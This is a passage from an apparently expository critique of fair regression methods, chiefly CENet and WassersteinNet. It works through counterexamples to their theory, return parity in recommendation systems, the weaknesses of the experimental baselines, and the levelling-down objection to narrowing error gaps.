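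Suppose the true value $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in group 0 and equally likely to be 1 or 2 in group 1, and the inputs contain enough information to compute both $Y$ and $A$. With the representation $Z=Y-A$, the pairs $(Z,Y)$ are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in group 0, and $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$ in group 1. Moving each point of group 0 up by 1 in $Y$ turns one group into the other, so the average distance moved is 1. No representation can make this distance smaller, because the true values alone are 1 apart on average. But at $Y=1$, the only true value the groups share, $Z$ is 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1.

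With the perfect representation, $Z=Y$, group 0 consists of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and group 1 of $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. Both groups have the same representation at $Y=1$, so they are conditionally aligned. But both ways of pairing the points across groups give an average distance of 2 (adding the differences in $Z$ and $Y$, as the proof does). The table compares these two representations and a constant one, using the best predictor for each, in a population with 70% of people in group 0.

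| Representation | Joint Wasserstein distance | $I(A;Z\mid Y)$ | Overall error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z=Y$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $Z=Y-A$ | 1 | 0.305 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

With a slope limit of 1, WassersteinNet's objective is $2\lambda$ for the perfect representation and $0.21+\lambda$ for $Z=Y-A$. When $\lambda$ exceeds 0.21, the objective is lower for $Z=Y-A$, which has an error gap of 0.40. CENet's penalty is zero for the perfect representation, which is therefore optimal for every $\lambda$.

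The first step of the proof correctly establishes that the joint distance is at least the distance between the label distributions. The next step is the claim that conditional alignment attains this minimum. But if the label distributions differ, the rearrangement has to pair some people who have different true values, and conditional alignment does not make their representations equal. Even if the claim were true, it would not follow that every representation at the minimum is aligned.

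All minimizers satisfy statistical parity. If the joint distance equals the label distance, the optimal rearrangement moves nothing in $Z$, so $Z$ has the same overall distribution in both groups, and so do the predictions. The lower bound on the summed error then applies in full. The representation $Z=Y-A$ gives group errors of 0.09 and 0.49. Their square roots add up to 1, the minimum in Zhao's sharper version of the bound. Zhao and Gordon already knew this kind of problem from domain adaptation, where a model trained on one population has to work on another. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), they and their coauthors warned that methods which match overall feature distributions are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

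How serious this problem is in practice depends on the scale of $Z$. The representation $Z=Y/100$ is as informative as $Z=Y$, but its joint distance is only 1.01. If the predictor can multiply by 100 again, the encoder can avoid most of the penalty by shrinking its output. That helps in this example, but the encoder could also avoid the penalty on a badly aligned representation by shrinking it. Mutual information does not change when $Z$ is rescaled, so the encoder in CENet cannot lower its penalty this way.

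Chemseddine, Hagemann and Wald (2023) found the same confusion between joint and conditional distances in work on inverse problems, where the task is to recover hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Their paper, *Y-Diagonal Couplings*, refutes a published claim that the joint Wasserstein distance equals the average of the conditional ones. In their counterexample, $Y$ is 0 or 1 equally often. One variable is 0 when $Y=0$ and $n$ when $Y=1$, and the other is $n$ when $Y=0$ and 0 when $Y=1$. For $n$ of at least 1, the conditional distances average $n$, but the joint distance stays at 1 because probability can move a distance of 1 across $Y$ instead of $n$ along the variable. The label distributions are identical in this example, so even where Theorem 3.4 holds, a small but nonzero joint distance does not guarantee that the groups are nearly aligned.

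*Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, the extended version by Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024), fixes this by forbidding movement across $Y$. This amounts to limiting the discriminator's slope in the features but not in $Y$. The resulting distance equals the average conditional distance. WassersteinNet could not adopt this directly, because the result assumes that $Y$ has the same distribution in both groups. If the distributions differ, a discriminator with no slope limit in $Y$ could push the groups' scores arbitrarily far apart using $Y$ alone. WassersteinNet would first have to reweight one group to match the other's label distribution, which works only for true values that occur in both groups.

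CENet avoids the problem because the information $Z$ and $Y$ together provide about the group is the sum of what $Y$ provides and what $Z$ adds, so a change in one part cannot offset the other. CENet's training target is therefore sounder than WassersteinNet's, but WassersteinNet trained more steadily in the experiments.

### The same approach for repeated decisions

A year later, three of the four authors and three new colleagues applied the approach to systems that make a series of decisions, such as a website that recommends one film after another. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2022) treats each group as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state (for instance, a user's history so far), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return is the total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied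 by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Return parity requires the expected return to be about the same in both groups. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar criterion for systems that learn several tasks.

Parity is sometimes impossible. If one group starts in a rewarding state, the other starts in an unrewarding one, and no action leads out of either, no choice of actions can close the gap. In general, Chi, Shen and colleagues prove that

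$$\text{return gap}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max|r_0-r_1|+R\,\Delta_\pi+d(\mu_0,\mu_1)\Big).$$

The first term is the largest difference between the groups' rewards for the same state and action. Like the label term in the regression bound, it is outside the method's control. $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_\pi$ measures how differently the system acts toward the two groups in the same state. The last term is the distance between the groups' state visitation distributions, which describe how often the system reaches each state, with later visits counting less. If rewards and actions are the same for both groups, only this term remains. (The paper drops the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ at that point, which makes the simplified bound too small, tenfold at $\gamma=0.9$. The method is unaffected.)

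The method therefore aligns state visitation. Each group has an encoder that turns states into features, and training brings the two sets of features closer together. One version uses the Wasserstein distance with a gradient penalty instead of clipping. The other uses maximum mean discrepancy, a distance estimated directly from samples without a discriminator. Each alignment step changes only the encoder of the group with the higher return, to reduce harm to the other group.

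Separate encoders weaken the link with the theorem. They can map the same state to different features, so two users with identical histories may get different recommendations, in which case $\Delta_\pi$ is no longer zero. Matching the features also doesn't guarantee that the groups visit the same states. And the system has to know a user's group when it makes recommendations, while the regression methods don't need this information.

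The experiments simulated users from film ratings (MovieLens) and book ratings (Book-Crossing), with 32 recommendations per user. The groups were either men and women or younger and older users. More frequent alignment reduced the return gap in all three settings but also lowered the overall return. The abstract, however, describes the method as maintaining performance. The version using maximum mean discrepancy trained more stably than the Wasserstein version, with slightly higher returns and slightly larger gaps. Chi, Shen and colleagues tried only one other fairness method, constrained policy optimization, and it failed to converge, so the results compare their method only with a system that ignores fairness.

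## Did the methods narrow the gap in experiments?

Chi and colleagues report that their methods gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and error gap on four of five datasets. This result is mostly due to WassersteinNet, because CENet sometimes failed to narrow the gap on three of those four. The baselines were also weaker than they appear.

### The five datasets

| Dataset | Size | Target | Sensitive attribute |
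|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 people | Income above 50,000 dollars (yes or no) | Gender |
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Reoffending within two years (yes or no) | Race (white or non-white) |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Whether at least 80% of residents are white |
| Law School | 1,823 students | Undergraduate grade average | Gender |
| Medical Insurance | 364 patients | Annual medical charges | Gender |

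Only the last three are ordinary regression problems. For Adult and COMPAS, Chi and colleagues code "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1 and train with squared error, citing evidence that this works about as well as the usual classification losses. The groups in Communities and Crime consist of places, so the error gap compares mostly white communities with more mixed ones, and a small town counts as much as a city.

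The medical data are simulated from US census statistics. The full dataset has 1,338 patients, but Chi and colleagues kept only 5% of the men (33) and 50% of the women (331) to imitate a small, unbalanced sample in which disparity is large.

Chi, Tian, Gordon and Zhao fixed the network architecture for each dataset, varied each method's trade-off setting and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the overall average for everyone scores 0. The error gap is in squared units of the target, so its size is not comparable across datasets whose targets have different scales.

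### The two baselines

In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudik and Wu (2019) proposed bounded group loss, which minimizes the overall error while keeping each group's error below a cap $\epsilon$. Their algorithm needs only an ordinary regression procedure, which it runs repeatedly with different weights on the groups. Since errors can't be negative, the cap also keeps the gap between groups below $\epsilon$, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. For example, a cap of 0.10 allows group errors of 0.09 and 0.02, a gap of 0.07.

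The other baseline, from Komiyama and colleagues (2018), limits the share of the variance in the predictions that group membership explains. This share is the coefficient of determination between the sensitive attribute and the predictions. Suppose two equally large groups have average predictions of 0.4 and 0.6, and the variance of all predictions is 0.05. The difference in averages accounts for 0.01 of that variance, so the coefficient is 0.2. With two groups, a coefficient of zero means the average predictions are equal. This is a weak form of statistical parity, and it doesn't involve prediction errors.

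### The results

In the figures, Chi and colleagues plot $R^2$ against the error gap. They conclude that the new methods reduced the gap more than the baselines on every dataset and had the highest $R^2$ for a given gap on all but Law School. On Law School, the gap shrank only with a large loss of accuracy. They suggest this is because the noise in the features differs between men and women, but they did not test that explanation. There was also little accuracy to lose on Law School, where $R^2$ was only about 0.14 with bounded group loss.

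A larger weight $\lambda$ on alignment usually lowered both $R^2$ and the gap, and made results vary more between runs. With CENet, however, raising $\lambda$ did not reduce the gap on Adult, Crime or Insurance, and it could lower accuracy considerably on Adult and Crime. CENet narrowed the gap without a large loss of accuracy only on COMPAS, where the gap was already small.

Chi and colleagues blame unstable training, which is consistent with the weak gradients that a cross-entropy discriminator can produce. Another possible reason on Adult is that strong alignment removes useful information from the representation, so predictions move toward the overall average. This should widen the error gap, because a model that predicts the average for everyone has a gap of 0.100 on Adult, compared with 0.073 for the most accurate baseline model. Even successful alignment might not have helped much,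 since the variant of CFAIR without the balanced loss hardly reduced the gap on Adult.

The results for CENet and WassersteinNet appear only in figures, but the longer version of the paper has tables for the baselines. The table below compares each baseline's loosest and tightest settings.

| Dataset | Baseline | $R^2$, loosest to tightest | Error gap, loosest to tightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Bounded group loss | 0.370 to 0.351 | 0.0726 to 0.0612 |
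| COMPAS | Bounded group loss | 0.151 to 0.148 | 0.0086 to 0.0072 |
| Crime | Bounded group loss | 0.538 to 0.392 | 0.0238 to 0.0189 |
| Law School | Bounded group loss | 0.141 to 0.141 | 0.0101 to 0.0094 |
| Insurance | Bounded group loss | 0.686 to 0.680 | 0.0144 to 0.0145 |
| COMPAS | Coefficient of determination | 0.115 to 0.103 | 0.0085 to 0.0064 |
| Crime | Coefficient of determination | 0.360 to 0.126 | 0.0343 to 0.0312 |
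| Insurance | Coefficient of determination | 0.269 to 0.271 | 0.0211 to 0.0203 |

The coefficient-of-determination method has no row for Adult because its memory use grows with the square of the number of people. Its Law School row is omitted here because the published one is doubtful. Seven of its eight entries are identical to those for Crime, and the eighth differs only in the last digit (0.3606 instead of 0.3603). Two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to agree this closely, so this is probably a copying error. The error is more likely in the Law School row, since an $R^2$ of 0.36 would be more than twice what bounded group loss achieved on that dataset.

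### How demanding was the comparison?

Chi and colleagues tried four caps per dataset for bounded group loss, but these produced only two distinct results. The new methods' curves were therefore compared with just two points per dataset. On COMPAS, the caps were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Converting $R^2$ back into squared error gives an overall error of about 0.21, so at least one group could not meet the two lower caps. The two higher ones had no visible effect. The paper tried no caps between 0.2 and 0.3, where the method could have traced a trade-off. On Adult, the lowest cap, 0.1, was below the overall error of 0.12, and the other three gave identical results.

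The coefficient-of-determination baseline has a different disadvantage, because Chi and colleagues used its original implementation, a kernel method, instead of the neural network. (A kernel method fits a linear model to a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs.) The baseline's loosest setting, $\epsilon=1$, imposes no constraint, since a coefficient of determination never exceeds 1. Even at that setting, its $R^2$ on Insurance was 0.27, against 0.69 for bounded group loss. Most of that difference must come from the underlying regression model, so it is weak evidence about the fairness constraint. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) explain in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* that the original algorithm does not directly accommodate neural networks. For their own comparison, they turned the coefficient into a penalty on the training loss so that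 a network could use it.

No baseline penalizes the error gap directly. The simplest such baseline would add $\lambda\,|\mathrm{Err}_0-\mathrm{Err}_1|$ to the training loss. Like CENet and WassersteinNet, it would need group labels during training, but it wouldn't need a discriminator. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether aligning representations helps enough to justify the added complexity. The classification method CFAIR would also have been a useful baseline on Adult and COMPAS, since it had nearly closed the gap in error rates on Adult.

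The Insurance results are the least reliable. A 30% test set contains about ten men, so the male group error is an average of about ten squared errors. If the target runs from 0 to 1, as the network's output does, one man whose prediction is off by 0.38 adds 0.0144 to that average, which is as large as the gap under bounded group loss. Averaging over ten seeds reduces chance differences from training, but it reduces the noise from having so few men only if each seed also draws a new sample or split. Chi and colleagues do not say whether it did.

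### The upper bound on real data

The label term in the upper bound, $8M^2\,d_{TV}(Y_0,Y_1)$, can be checked with the Adult and COMPAS data. With labels of 0 and 1, $M$ would be 1, but subtracting 0.5 from every label and prediction reduces $M$ to 0.5 without changing the errors. The label term is then twice the difference in base rates.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates in the two groups | 0.312 and 0.114 | 0.383 and 0.523 |
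| Label term of the bound | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Gap with the loosest bounded group loss | 0.073 | 0.009 |
| Gap when predicting the average for everyone | 0.100 | 0.013 |

The label term alone is more than five times the observed gap on Adult and more than thirty times the gap on COMPAS. The sharper constant of $4M^2$ would halve these ratios, but the bound would still be far too loose to predict the size of a gap.

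The distance between the groups' label distributions also doesn't explain why the datasets differ so much. That distance on COMPAS is about 70% of the distance on Adult, but the gap is only 12% as large. How common each label is overall seems to matter more. About 46% of the defendants in COMPAS reoffended, so a model that predicts close to the average makes errors of similar size on both labels, and a higher share of reoffenders in one group has little effect on the gap. In Adult, only 25% of people have a high income, so models tend to predict low values and make their largest errors on high earners, who are more often men. The last row of the table isolates this effect because a constant prediction uses no information about individuals.

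For the other three datasets, Chi and colleagues only plot the label distributions. Estimating the total variation distance would be hard anyway, because few people share exactly the same true value and the result would depend on how nearby values were grouped.

### Who gains when the gap narrows?

A smaller error gap can mean that predictions improved for the worse-served group or that they deteriorated for the other one. Chi and colleagues do not report the group errors separately. But the overall error is an average of the two, weighted by group size, so anyone who knows the overall error and the gap can recover them. If a share $\pi$ of people belongs to the group with the larger error, then

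$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worse}}=\mathrm{Err}+(1-\pi)\times\text{gap},\qquad \mathrm{Err}_{\text{better}}=\mathrm{Err}-\pi\times\text{gap}.$$

In the Adult dataset, men make up 67.5% of the data, and the variance of the target is about 0.186. If the test set has the same composition and men have the larger error, as they did in Zhao and Gordon's experiment, then tightening bounded group loss narrowed the gap by making predictions for women worse. The error for women rose from 0.069 to 0.080, while the error for men stayed at 0.141.

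COMPAS shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The larger of the two group errors stayed at about 0.215, regardless of which group had it, and the smaller rose from about 0.206 to 0.208. On Crime, error rose even for the worse-served communities. The target has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the drop in $R^2$ from 0.538 to 0.392 means that overall error rose by almost 0.008, while the gap fell by only 0.005.

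These results are for a baseline designed to protect the worse-served group. WassersteinNet may have done better, and the formula gives a way to judge it. On Adult, men gain only if $R^2$ falls by less than 0.017 for each 0.01 reduction in the gap. A table of the new methods' results would show whether they did better than the baseline.

In political philosophy this is the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit named. If equality is good in itself, then in a world where some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one respect. Many people find this absurd, since it benefits nobody. Applied to prediction, the objection is that making a forecast worse for women doesn't help men.

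Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still be wrong overall. On this view, an error gap is worth measuring, but a smaller gap does not justify a model unless the loss of accuracy is also acceptable. Parfit discussed an alternative, the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. It gives no reason to harm the better-off group. Its nearest counterpart in regression is to ignore the gap and either minimize the higher group error or cap it, as bounded group loss does.

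Another reply is that making predictions less accurate for one group can help the other, depending on what the predictions are for. Suppose an insurer can forecast men's costs much more precisely than women's, and uses the forecasts to attract low-cost customers and avoid high-cost ones. Low-cost men then get good offers that low-cost women do not. This disadvantage comes from the difference in accuracy, and making the forecasts for men less precise could remove it. The reply is weaker in medicine, where a patient generally benefits from an accurate forecast regardless of how accurate it is for others.

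### Later work on fair regression

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of CENet or WassersteinNet. In the closest experiment, Zhao penalized the Wasserstein distance between representations of law students, but he is one of the methods' inventors, and that penalty did not use the true values.

Work from 2025 and 2026 that tries to equalize regression errors is also scarce. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* adopts the error gap as its measure, but most recent papers on fair regression pursue some version of statistical parity:

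- *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) requires full parity and measures accuracy by the distance from the best predictor that satisfies it.
- Petrulionyte and colleagues equalize only the average predictions. They penalize the variance of these averages across values of the sensitive attribute, which may be continuous and have many dimensions. A second regression estimates the averages during training.
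- Charpentier and colleagues adjust a finished model's predictions at selected quantiles or thresholds.
- Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only above a threshold, for example among patients whose predicted risk is high enough for intensive monitoring.
- Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, allow the groups' prediction distributions to differ by up to a chosen Wasserstein distance.

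All of these constraints use the predictions but not the true values, so a model can satisfy them and still be much less accurate for one group. One of the rules that Wang and colleagues derive compares people at the same rank within their own groups. Suppose the groups are equally large, the median forecast is 5,000 dollars for women and 6,000 for men, and the largest difference allowed at any rank is 400. The rule moves the two forecasts to 5,300 and 5,700. Whether this narrows or widens the error gap depends on what these people actually spend.

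Except for the method of Petrulionyte and colleagues, these approaches require a person's group to make a prediction, because they apply a different adjustment to each group. CENet and WassersteinNet use that information only in training, which matters where a lender or insurer may not use gender or race in its decisions.
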